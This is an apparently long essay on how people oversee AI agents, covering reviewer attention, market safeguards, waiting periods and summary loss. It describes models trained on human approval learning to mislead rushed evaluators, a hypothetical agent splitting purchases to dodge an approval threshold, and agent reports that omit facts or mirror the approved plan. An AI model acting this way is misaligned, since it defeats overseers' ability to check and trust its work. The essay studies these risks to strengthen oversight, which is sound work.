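*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied whether 248 people trusted an AI agent's plans for six everyday tasks, including payments and travel bookings. The agent wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. The plans for the three high-risk tasks were flawed, and the other three were sound. Participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted the flawed ones about as often as the sound ones. Depending on the task and group, they trusted the flawed plans in 79% to 97% of cases and the sound plans in 81% to 97%.

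Other participants could edit the plans. In one task, the plan had put two actions into a single step, so the agent missed a transaction. None of the participants who had to use this plan as written got the right result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. But editing also lowered the quality of the three plans that were already sound, from a perfect score of 5 to averages between 4.3 and 4.8. Participants did the study online with imaginary stakes, so they had less reason to read closely than someone spending their own money.

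Making people think before they approve a plan might help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before deciding, some participants had to answer questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some had to do both, and some did neither.

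People who answered the questions about assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered the what-if questions, but they didn't do reliably better than people who answered no questions. Their judgments were more accurate on average than those of the no-question group in the raw data, but less accurate after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful. These results only weakly support the idea that a few well-chosen questions can make up for a lack of attention.

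### How developers supervise agents

Professional developers nevertheless put much of their effort into plans. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work and identified four kinds of oversight:

- *A priori control* means setting limits before the agent starts, such as a list of files it must never delete.
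- *Co-planning* means working out the approach with the agent, often by breaking the job into small pieces that are easy to test.
- *Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent work and stepping in if it goes wrong. Developers rarely did this.
- *Post hoc review* means checking the finished work, and was the kind that developers discussed most.

How much developers checked depended on the job. One developer, working on software with many connected parts, said "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a short-lived demo.

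Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with agents and divided supervision into seven stages based on what they saw. When they applied these stages to discussions on Reddit, they found that developers coped by concentrating their effort in planning. Developers also handed some supervision to other agents and wrote down advice they kept repeating, so that agents could reuse it. People who post on Reddit about how they work may not be typical, but the emphasis on planning fits Anthropic's figures.

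The developers in the interviews also took shortcuts when reviewing finished work. They skimmed summaries and code for anything that looked odd, and tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit".

Another shortcut was to treat the plan as a faithful account of what the agent did. This saves a lot of reading, but it failed badly on one travel task in He and colleagues' experiment. The plan was correct, yet the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the instructions. Only 6% of the results were right when the agent carried out the original plan without human involvement, compared with 23% when people could step in during the work. That agent was far weaker than current ones, so the numbers are out of date, but the study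 still shows why a person who has carefully approved a plan may need to check whether the agent followed it.

Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works. They gave 36 people six programming tasks to do with an agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a mistake but passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 mistakes for which the researchers had results, even though the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. In 79% of the cases where participants missed the mistake, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

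Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Correcting a mistake takes time as well as finding it, so five more minutes might not have been enough for the others. Participants chose their own pace, so a deadline didn't make them stop early, but passing checks gave them a reason to think they had finished.

The interviews have clear limits. They took place in July and August 2025, and the researchers and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks. Today's agents often work alone for hours, so a skim covers a much smaller share of their work, and the shortcuts are probably riskier.

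### Reviewing against the clock

Few experiments have given reviewers of AI work a deadline. One that did is *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), in which 12 employees of a technology company judged answers that an agent had found by browsing the web. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and had about five minutes per answer, with a timer that turned red when the time was up. They judged four answers using an ordinary record of the agent's steps and the other four using a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

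Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary record and 77% with the new display. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each. The gain came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected when using the ordinary record. The new display also made people more confident about the wrong answers they accepted, raising their average confidence rating from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

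Time alone doesn't explain the errors. With the ordinary record, people spent an average of 4 minutes 12 seconds on wrong answers they accepted and 4 minutes 31 seconds on those they caught. In an earlier round of the research, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach seemed sensible. "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," one wrote. But a sensible approach can still produce a wrong answer if the agent misreads one page. The final experiment can't show how much more people would have caught with half an hour, because everyone had the same time limit.

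Reviewers in a hurry are also easier to mislead. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied a common training method that rewards a model for answers people approve of. Evaluators had between 3 and 10 minutes per question. After the models were trained, evaluators approved their answers more often, even though the models had not become better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for questions about long texts and 18.3% for programming problems. Although nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, they learned to argue more convincingly for wrong answers and to write faulty programs that were harder to check. These models are now old, but developers who train on the approval of hurried people still create the same incentive.

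The experiments with planted or known errors give very different detection rates:

| Study | How common the errors were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One request in a whole session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Two of six tasks, plus two with visible failures | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Four of eight answers | 54% |
| Yan, judging every action | Seven of 18 actions | About 60% |

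The lowest detection rate comes from the study in which errors were rarest. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity was the cause, but that explanation would fit the older research on people monitoring radar and dials. Real approvals are probably most like Anthropic's experiment, since most agents behave well most of the time. Laboratory studies in which a third or half of the items are bad may therefore overstate how well human review works.

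### 1.2 seconds a claim

Outside software, organisations rarely publish how long their reviewers take, but Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) obtained internal records of review times at the American health insurer Cigna for the ProPublica article *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. A computer system compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for that diagnosis, and flagged the claims that didn't match. Company doctors then signed off the refusals in batches.

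Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, enough time to read about five words at a normal speed. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said the system helped it pay claims for routine procedures faster.

The software was a simple matching program, not an AI agent, and the doctors were approving refusals. But they were much like a person with too many AI plans to review, because they had the formal authority to reject the software's decisions but so many cases that they had almost no time to do so. They also had little to lose from a mistake, since a wrongly refused patient had to pay the bill or appeal. The records don't show how many of the refusals were wrong.

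Some claims could have received a real review despite the average of 1.2 seconds. A doctor who spent two minutes on one claim in every hundred, and no time on the other 99, would have the same average. That could be a sensible way to work if the doctor picked the right claim. An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers are reading should therefore record the time spent on each case, especially the cases where a mistake would do the most damage.

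### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents can impair reviewers in ways that a night's rest doesn't fix. Applying Bainbridge's point about lost practice, they say that someone who approves an agent's work all day does less of that work themselves, and so gradually loses the knowledge needed to judge it. After a steady stream of harmless requests, the reviewer also learns to approve quickly.

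They also describe how training could make this worse. AI developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the system did well. If tired people approve confident, easily skimmed plans, a system trained on their approvals will produce more such plans, even if no developer intends it, and people will then look even less closely. Wen and colleagues showed that training on human approval can make errors harder for people to spot, but it is still only a prediction that worse oversight will train worse systems in a continuing cycle.

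The case for lasting damage depends partly on whether using agents weakens people's skills, because skilled people catch more mistakes. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. If years of relying on agents turned advanced programmers into intermediate ones, they would miss more. One person interviewed for the same research felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite studies of skill loss under automation. They also cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI help, though writing an essay is quite different from checking an agent's work. Finally, they cite an interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Passi co-wrote, but interviews at a single point in time can't show a decline.

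Other findings are evidence against a simple decline in oversight. In the programming experiment, people who often used agents caught about as many hidden mistakes as people who rarely did, though with only 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. Participants also improved during the session, fixing 28% of the hidden mistakes in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their earlier work. People may therefore be able to learn to oversee agents if they find out what they missed, which they often don't in ordinary work.

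A third of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey had become less careful about permission requests. That doesn't necessarily mean they had lost ability, because taking less care can be a reasonable response to an agent that has proved reliable. To find out whether using agents reduces ability, researchers would have to test the same people's unaided skill before and after months of using them, and compare the results with those of people who kept doing the work by hand.

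Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi give two reasons why people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The first is that an agent asks people to authorise actions across a plan that is still unfolding, whereas a search engine gives them a page to evaluate. The second is that agents are changing faster than people can get used to them. The second reason seems stronger, because a reviewer who has learned one model's typical mistakes may have to start again when the next model makes different ones.

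One remedy they suggest is planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers notice. Anthropic's swapped command was a test of this kind, and it shows that a company could run such tests on a large scale. Planted errors might also keep people alert, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These samples are small, but if the effect is real, an employer would have to plant errors very often, and reviewers who are already short of time would have to deal with each one.

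## What did markets do when trading became too fast for people, and could AI be made to wait?

Financial markets faced this problem years before AI agents did. *High-frequency trading* is buying and selling by computer programs that respond to a price change within milliseconds. A person needs about a fifth of a second to press a button when a light comes on, so nobody approves the individual orders. According to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash?* (2010), high-frequency firms often hold a share for less than a second and make a tiny profit on each of a vast number of trades. On 6 May 2010, 17 of these firms accounted for between 40% and 50% of American share trading by value, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010) by Gregg Berman, an official at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator.

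### The Flash Crash

At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a bet on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and the fund company wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. It used a program set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes this account from the joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates such contracts.

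The company had made a sale of similar size before, with people handling part of it, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This time the program took about 20 minutes to finish a job that would normally take several hours.

High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, much of the volume came from high-frequency firms passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded about 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. The program counted all this as volume and sold faster. Meanwhile, outstanding buy orders fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 five minutes later. The E-mini lost 5.1% in 13 minutes.

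At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange didn't match any of them. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and over the next 23 minutes it rose by 6.4%.

The five-second halt may have worked by letting buy orders build up. It can't have worked by giving people time to understand the problem, because five seconds is only long enough to read about 20 words. The mutual fund company's program kept selling until 2:51, and the price rose anyway, so the recovery didn't depend on that seller stopping. But this is one case, and a halt after a steep fall will sometimes come near the bottom by luck.

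Individual shares had no trading halt that applied across all exchanges. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, some at a penny or less. Many firms that would normally have bought had withdrawn. They told Berman's colleagues that they couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data fault. Procter & Gamble shares were down 23% at one point, when Berman calculated that about $25 million of buying would have matched the selling. The buyers didn't appear, and a minute later the shares were down 36%.

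The SEC then needed three months to assemble the share-trading records for that afternoon, and its staff analysed them mostly minute by minute because finer detail wasn't reliable. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse by rushing to sell ahead of slower traders, but didn't cause it.

### Knight Capital's unread emails

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of an installation mistake, the SEC found in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician installing a new program on the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market missed one of them, and nobody checked the work.

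The new program reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it, so it started up when orders reached the eighth server. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once an order was complete, so the server kept trading. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second.

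Knight's staff could have found the fault in the hour and a half before the market opened. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them before trading began.

At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The limit didn't restrict trading because Knight hadn't connected it to the system that sent orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, so anyone watching had to remember it. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers left the servers running while they looked for the cause, and one attempted repair removed the new program from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg then started up on those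 too. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million.

### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars. One unit cost over $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion, spread across 349 stocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined the bank £27.8 million.

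The trader did check the total. But a data feed had failed, and the system had filled in a price of minus one, so the total showed as minus 58,000,000. That looked like the expected number, and the trader clicked "Execute".

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible. Sixty-five were *hard blocks*, which a trader can't override. The rest were *soft blocks*, which the trader could dismiss all at once without scrolling down. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the warning about the order's total size was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because of the missing data. (This second regulator supervises the soundness of large British banks, and fined Citigroup a further £33.9 million.) The trader dismissed the soft blocks. A last box showed the true value of the remaining order, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

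By then the hard blocks had removed $248 billion of the order. Later automatic checks stopped or suspended another $170 billion. The trading program was also designed to sell slowly, over the whole day, to avoid moving prices. So when the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it, Citigroup had sold only $1.4 billion of shares. It lost $48 million, and a broad index of European shares briefly fell by just over 4%.

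Citigroup had people whose job was to catch this. The staff who usually did the monitoring were on leave, and the desk covering for them didn't pass on 284 alerts about oversized orders. It called others at the bank to ask why the market was falling. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

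The trader found the mistake while checking a colleague's booking. A risk screen should have shown a position of plus $1.075 billion, but it showed minus $800 million, and the figure was dropping fast. The trader knew what number to expect, so the error was obvious at a glance.

### Approving the limits instead of the orders

Nobody could have prevented Knight's loss by approving its orders one at a time. At one second each, 4 million trades would take a person 46 days without sleep. Regulators instead require firms to set limits in advance and have machines enforce them.

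In the United States, this requirement is the SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010. A broker must have controls designed to block an order before it reaches the market if it would take the firm or a customer past a preset capital or credit limit. The controls must also catch orders that look like duplicates or have an abnormal price or size. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule already applied to Knight, which broke it. Knight's unwanted position grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so a working $2 million limit would have stopped the orders almost immediately.

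Firms also approve the trading program itself. British regulators expect a firm to test every algorithm before using it and periodically afterward. Citigroup tested its systems one at a time, so it never saw how a mistaken order would pass from one to the next.

If limits and testing both fail, a firm can use a *kill switch*, which cancels its live orders and blocks new ones. If a person has to operate it, the firm can again respond only as fast as that person. In May 2021, a different fault at Citigroup sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for shares in one company. The exchange noticed at 14:27. Citigroup's technicians asked for permission to cancel the orders and had finished by 14:45, but by then the system had produced 1,066,493 orders. An earlier software change had accidentally turned off the check for duplicate orders, so Citigroup's own monitors received no alert.

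People in this system approve limits and programs instead of individual orders. This uses their attention far better, because one decision covers millions of orders. But people can neglect limits just as they neglect orders. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of such orders since 2013. London had none, and the FCA concluded that one would have stopped the whole $444 billion. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the price move that would suspend an order from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the change until after the incident two years later.

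In another of Citigroup's systems, traders changed a size limit about 985 times in 14 months without the approval that the bank's policy required, unaware that they needed it. At Knight, the chief executive signed a certificate that didn't state what the Market Access Rule required, because of a drafting error he hadn't noticed. Eight senior employees had signed off on a report with a similar error.

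Soft warnings, which traders could override, worked worst. Citigroup's auditors reported in 2020 that nobody was checking whether traders had good reasons for overriding them. Later that year, a trader clicked through a pop-up that would have revealed a software fault, and explained that traders saw that pop-up all the time. People who use coding agents are in a similar position when most of the permission requests they see are harmless.

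### Do trading halts work?

A trading halt makes every trader wait, so it's the closest market equivalent to making AI wait. After the Flash Crash, American exchanges began a trial in which they paused trading in any large company's shares if the price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. They paused about a dozen stocks in the first few months. Berman called the trial a success, but he thought price bands would be better because trading could continue inside them.

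Kirilenko and colleagues also favour short pauses, followed by an auction to restart trading, because a pause removes the advantage of being first and makes traders respond together. On 6 May 2010, many firms used their own pauses, which began at different times. Berman compared the result to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, so many people can't see the field.

The best-known evidence against halts comes from China. On 4 January 2016, it introduced a *circuit breaker* for its whole stock market. A fall of 5% in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% closed the market for the day. The market hit both limits on the first day. On 7 January it hit both again and closed less than half an hour after opening. The authorities withdrew the breaker that night.

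China's securities regulator blamed the *magnet effect*. As prices approach the limit, investors hurry to sell before a halt traps them, which pushes prices to the limit. Share prices were already falling, partly because of worries about the currency, so the breaker probably wasn't the only cause. But its two limits were close together, so after the first halt investors had good reason to expect the second.

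The American version has wider gaps between its limits. It stops trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 7%, and again at 13%. In March 2020 it halted the market on four days, and the market did not reach the second limit on any of them. This suggests halts can work if the limits are far enough apart, though six days in two very different markets are weak evidence.

AI agents could produce a magnet effect without panic. Suppose an agent needs approval for purchases above $10,000 and its developer has trained it to finish jobs quickly. It may learn to split a larger purchase into three orders of $9,900, none of which needs approval.

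### Where the comparison with AI plans fails

Trading limits work because trades are similar enough to add up in dollars. A bank can total thousands of them, compare the result with last month's, and block anything far outside the usual range. An AI plan involves money, people's jobs, privacy, legal duties and goodwill, which can't be combined into a single total. In the payroll example, a spending limit wouldn't have caught the lost pension top-up, because the plan reduced spending.

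Approving a trading program also makes sense because the program does much the same job every day. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the European Union's AI Act is based on a similar assumption, that a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is in use. They think agents undermine this assumption because an agent can plan and adapt over a long series of actions.

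Exchanges can also undo some of a market's mistakes. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the Flash Crash, according to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*. But uncertainty about which trades will stand may make traders less willing to trade, according to the official report, as covered in Benzinga's *SEC Report Lessons Learned From the Flash Crash*. If an AI emails every donor to a charity, however, or tells a supplier's secret to its competitor, nobody can undo it.

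Stopping halfway is also usually safer in a market than in an AI's plan. An investor who has sold half a holding just has a smaller holding. If an AI stops halfway through moving a charity's payroll to a new provider, it may have ended the old contract without starting the new one, so nobody gets paid. A principal who wants to be able to pause a plan therefore needs to know before it starts where it can safely stop.

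### How long should a plan wait?

An AI system doesn't have to act as soon as its plan is ready. Anthropic's agents already spend most of an interactive session waiting for people, and software can enforce a waiting period as easily as an exchange enforces a halt. The wait should continue for as long as

expected loss prevented by one more day > cost of one more day's delay

Suppose a new payroll contract would save a charity $600 a day, so each day of waiting costs $600. There is a 2% chance that the plan contains a flaw that would cost $200,000, an expected loss of $4,000. If the plan is flawed and the charity circulates it, there is a 50% chance each day that somebody finds the flaw, if nobody has already.

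| Day of waiting | Expected loss prevented | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| First | $2,000 | $600 |
| Second | $1,000 | $600 |
| Third | $500 | $600 |

The charity should wait two days. That leaves it $1,800 better off on average than acting at once, even though a quarter of the flaws would still get through.

The answer changes if the charity can reverse the decision. Suppose it could return to the old supplier for $10,000 and was sure to notice any flaw before the damage was done. The expected loss would then be only $200, and the first day of waiting would prevent $100 of it, so the charity should switch immediately. Being able to undo a plan can replace waiting, but only if somebody notices the flaw in time, which might not happen with the pension top-up.

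Waiting also doesn't by itself increase the principal's attention budget. If the review load is above 1, holding every plan for two days delays decisions without shortening the queue. Waiting helps more when it lets other people review the plan. The director might need hours to find the line about pensions, while one of the eleven part-time workers, given two days to comment, might spot it in a minute.

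### When waiting makes things worse

Knight lost about $10 million for every minute its engineers spent looking for the fault. They would have done better to disconnect the servers before looking for the cause, even at the risk of interrupting customers' orders unnecessarily.

A company under cyberattack faces the same choice. Suppose an AI monitoring its network warns that an intruder has probably taken over a server, and such warnings are right 90% of the time. Each minute of delay lets a real intruder do $5,000 of damage, and disconnecting a server by mistake costs $20,000. If the AI waits ten minutes for a person to check, the expected damage is $45,000. The check would save at most $2,000 on average by preventing a needless disconnection, so the AI should disconnect the server immediately.

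During an attack, it makes sense to let the AI take emergency steps that people can reverse, and to make it wait before taking others. The company can reconnect a server that the AI disconnected once a person has looked at the evidence, but it may never recover files that the AI deleted to get rid of an intruder. An attacker who knows the AI can act without waiting may try to trigger false alarms so that it disconnects the company's own servers. A cap on how many servers the AI can disconnect in an hour would limit the damage from false alarms, but it would also help a real intruder who spreads quickly.

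### Faster rivals

Competition gives people another reason not to wait. Suppose that two companies could each avoid $2 million of expected losses by holding their AI's plans for review, but a company that waits while its rival doesn't loses $3 million of business to the rival. If both wait, each is $2 million better off than if neither does. If only one waits, it ends up $1 million worse off and its rival gains $3 million. Each company therefore does better by not waiting, whatever the other does, and both miss out on the $2 million.

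A trading halt solves this problem because an exchange can stop every trader at once. AI companies have no equivalent body that can stop them all, and governments tend to act slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest.

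A single AI company can still choose to wait. Suppose a company delays training its next model by six weeks to improve its security, while its smaller research projects and its competitors carry on. Dangerous capabilities might then arrive only a few days later. The delay could still be worth much more than those few days if the company's staff use the six weeks to close a security hole before the new model exists.

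The company could also hold back each new model for two weeks before using it for research that makes AI more capable. That wait would be more like approving a plan. A new model could write far more plans in two weeks of research than the company's staff could read, but one decision to hold the model back would postpone them all.

Testing during the wait may reveal some of the model's faults, but it's less likely to reveal those that appear only when the model does weeks of real research, since the wait doesn't allow that research. Similarly, Power Peg stayed on Knight's servers for nine years and caused trouble only when real orders reached it.

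## Can a summary keep what the decision needs?

Waiting gives a principal more time but doesn't shorten the plan. An AI can summarize a 100,000-word plan in 2,500 words, which a person can read in ten minutes. Whether the summary helps depends on which facts it keeps.

### What a summary can safely leave out

Every summary treats some different plans as if they were the same. If a summary doesn't give the supplier's address, a plan with a supplier in Leeds and an otherwise identical plan with a supplier in York look alike. That does no harm if the principal would give both plans the same answer. A summary is *lossless* for a decision if it merges two versions of a plan only when the principal, knowing and understanding both in full, would answer both the same way. Writing *s*(*x*) for the summary of plan *x* and *a*(*x*) for the principal's fully informed answer, the condition is

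if *s*(*x*) = *s*(*y*), then *a*(*x*) = *a*(*y*)

Whether a summary is lossless therefore depends on the decision and the person making it, as well as on the text. In the payroll example, suppose the new contract would save the charity $18,000, but the director would count losing the pension top-up as a $30,000 harm. The contract may also have a $3,000 exit fee.

| Version | Pension top-up | Exit fee | Value to the director | Answer |
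|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Kept | None | $18,000 | Approve |
| B | Kept | $3,000 | $15,000 | Approve |
| C | Dropped | None | −$12,000 | Refuse |
| D | Dropped | $3,000 | −$15,000 | Refuse |

A summary that leaves out the fee merges A with B and C with D, so it is lossless. A summary that gives the fee but leaves out the top-up merges A with C. If the director believes that 80% of such contracts keep the top-up, then after reading that there is no fee, the director expects to gain 0.8 × $18,000 − 0.2 × $12,000 = $12,000 and approves. If the contract is really version C, the director would have refused it had the summary covered the top-up.

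If the summary mentioned the top-up, the director would approve only version A and expect to gain $14,400. The missing line is therefore worth $2,400 on average. It would take about four seconds to read, which costs about ten cents at $100 an hour. The summary had plenty of room for the line, but to include it, the AI had to know that the top-up would matter to this director.

Checking details one at a time also doesn't guarantee that a summary keeps what the decision needs. Suppose a plan saves $18,000 before two fees of $10,000 each. The approver would still approve the plan with either fee alone, so an AI that tests each fee separately could omit both, even though together they turn the saving into a $2,000 loss.

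In theory, an AI that can correctly predict the principal's decision could shorten its summary to one word, "approve" or "refuse", without losing anything the decision needs. That summary would be useless as a safeguard, because the principal would have nothing to check.

### Why less information can help

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem comparing two sources of information. The first is at least as good for every decision-maker, whatever their aims and beliefs, if and only if someone could produce the second from the first by discarding or scrambling information, without making new observations. An AI that writes a summary from a plan alone produces it this way. An ideal decision-maker therefore never does better with the summary than with the plan, since they could write the summary themselves and act on it. If the summary is lossless, they do equally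 well.

Blackwell's theorem applies to a decision-maker who needs no time or effort to read and understand everything. A person with ten minutes has to choose between the 2,500 words of the plan they happen to reach and 2,500 words that the AI selected. The theorem doesn't rank those two options, because in general neither text can be derived from the other.

Ten minutes of reading the plan at random gave the principal a 1 in 40 chance of reaching one decisive sentence. A summary that keeps half of all such sentences raises that chance to 1 in 2, which is 20 times better. If the decision depends on three scattered sentences, the chance of seeing all three rises from about 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 8, assuming that the summary keeps or drops each one independently. A reader in a hurry can therefore learn more of what the decision needs from even a rather bad summary than from the plan itself, but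 that doesn't make the summary good enough to base an approval on.

### Summaries in layers

An AI can build a *layered summary* of a long plan as follows:

1. Cut the plan into sections short enough to summarise in one go.
2. Summarise each section.
3. Join neighbouring summaries and summarise the result.
4. Repeat until one summary is left.

Only the bottom layer summarizes the plan itself. If the summary of section 40 leaves out the pension top-up, no later layer can restore it, however capable the AI is, because the fact is no longer in the text the AI receives. Each added layer also makes losing a detail more likely. A detail with a 90% chance of surviving each layer has a 66% chance of surviving four, and at 80% a layer the chance falls to 41%.

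Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried this method on novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They used versions of GPT-3, which could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. An average book was split into about 200 passages of roughly 450 words. The model reduced these to about 20 summaries, then to a handful, and finally to one of under 300 words.

People trained the model by writing sample summaries and choosing the better of two attempts. They compared each summary with the text one layer below it rather than with the whole book, so a single judgment took minutes, whereas reading a book took over 12 hours. But if a lower layer contained a mistake, a summary that faithfully repeated it could still get a good mark.

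Wu and colleagues' final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020, none of which the model had seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, which is consistent with errors building up from layer to layer.

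In one error, the model read a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* in which somebody asks for a character's hand, and reported a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter, which the model did not see, makes clear that the request is for a dance. Wu and colleagues also worried about themes spread thinly through a book, such as a slow build-up of resentment, where each hint is too small to be included in its chapter's summary. A plan can likewise do harm through several small changes in different sections.

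The scores are out of date, since current models can read a whole novel at once and summarise it far better. But summaries are again built from other summaries when an AI divides a job among subagents and reads only their reports, and the person approving the plan still has only ten minutes to review it.

### What AI summaries leave out

Some summaries keep a claim but drop its limits. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries of scientific texts, produced by ten well-known models, with the originals. Most of the models produced summaries with broader claims than the research made, even when the instructions asked for accuracy. Three of them, including ChatGPT-4o, did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The same error in a summary of a plan would turn "this supplier is reliable for charities with under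 50 staff" into "this supplier is reliable", so the summary would read the same whether or not the plan suited the charity.

Those models are now old, but the newer ones tested tended to do worse, so there was no sign at the time that progress alone would fix the problem. More recent tests examine coding agents' reports on their own work, which are closer to what an approver reads.

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents work through 37 software problems in four stages: investigating, fixing, testing and assessing the remaining risk. An AI model extracted facts from the full records of these jobs, turned them into 4,799 questions, and then tried to answer the questions from different amounts of material. The reading times below assume six characters a word and 250 words a minute.

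| Material | Time for a person to read it | Score on the questions |
|---|---|---|
| A structured summary | 2 minutes | 45% |
| All the agent's reports to the user | 4 minutes | 52% |
| Everything shown on the terminal | 17 minutes | 74% |
| The full record | Much longer | 93% |

A lossless summary could leave out most of these facts, so 52% isn't bad in itself. But Xu and colleagues also had two AI models pick the questions that would matter to a supervisor. On the questions both picked, the reports scored 55% and the full record 91%. The reports were hardly any better at keeping the facts that mattered than at keeping facts in general.

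One agent working on Django, a toolkit for building websites, noticed that certain users who changed their password might get a server error on their other devices instead of a normal logout. Its progress reports didn't convey this. More often, a report mentioned something but gave too little detail to answer a question about it. One human judge attributed 55% of the lost information to missing detail and 42% to facts the report didn't mention. The other judge's figures were 59% and 34%. Mentioning a missing fact without giving detail made no detectable difference.

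No human readers took part, and questions written by an AI may favour exact file names that a supervisor wouldn't need. The tasks were also fairly easy. But when Xu and colleagues repeated the measurement using a different company's model to write, answer and mark the questions, they found almost the same gap between reports and record, 40 points.

Evidence from everyday use supports the same conclusion. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used agents on their own projects. An agent's final report referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is reasonable, because nobody needs to hear about every file an agent opened. More worryingly, reports were no fuller in sessions where the user later had to correct the work. Also, the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report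 tended to resemble the plan instead of the work, which would reassure a principal who had approved the plan.

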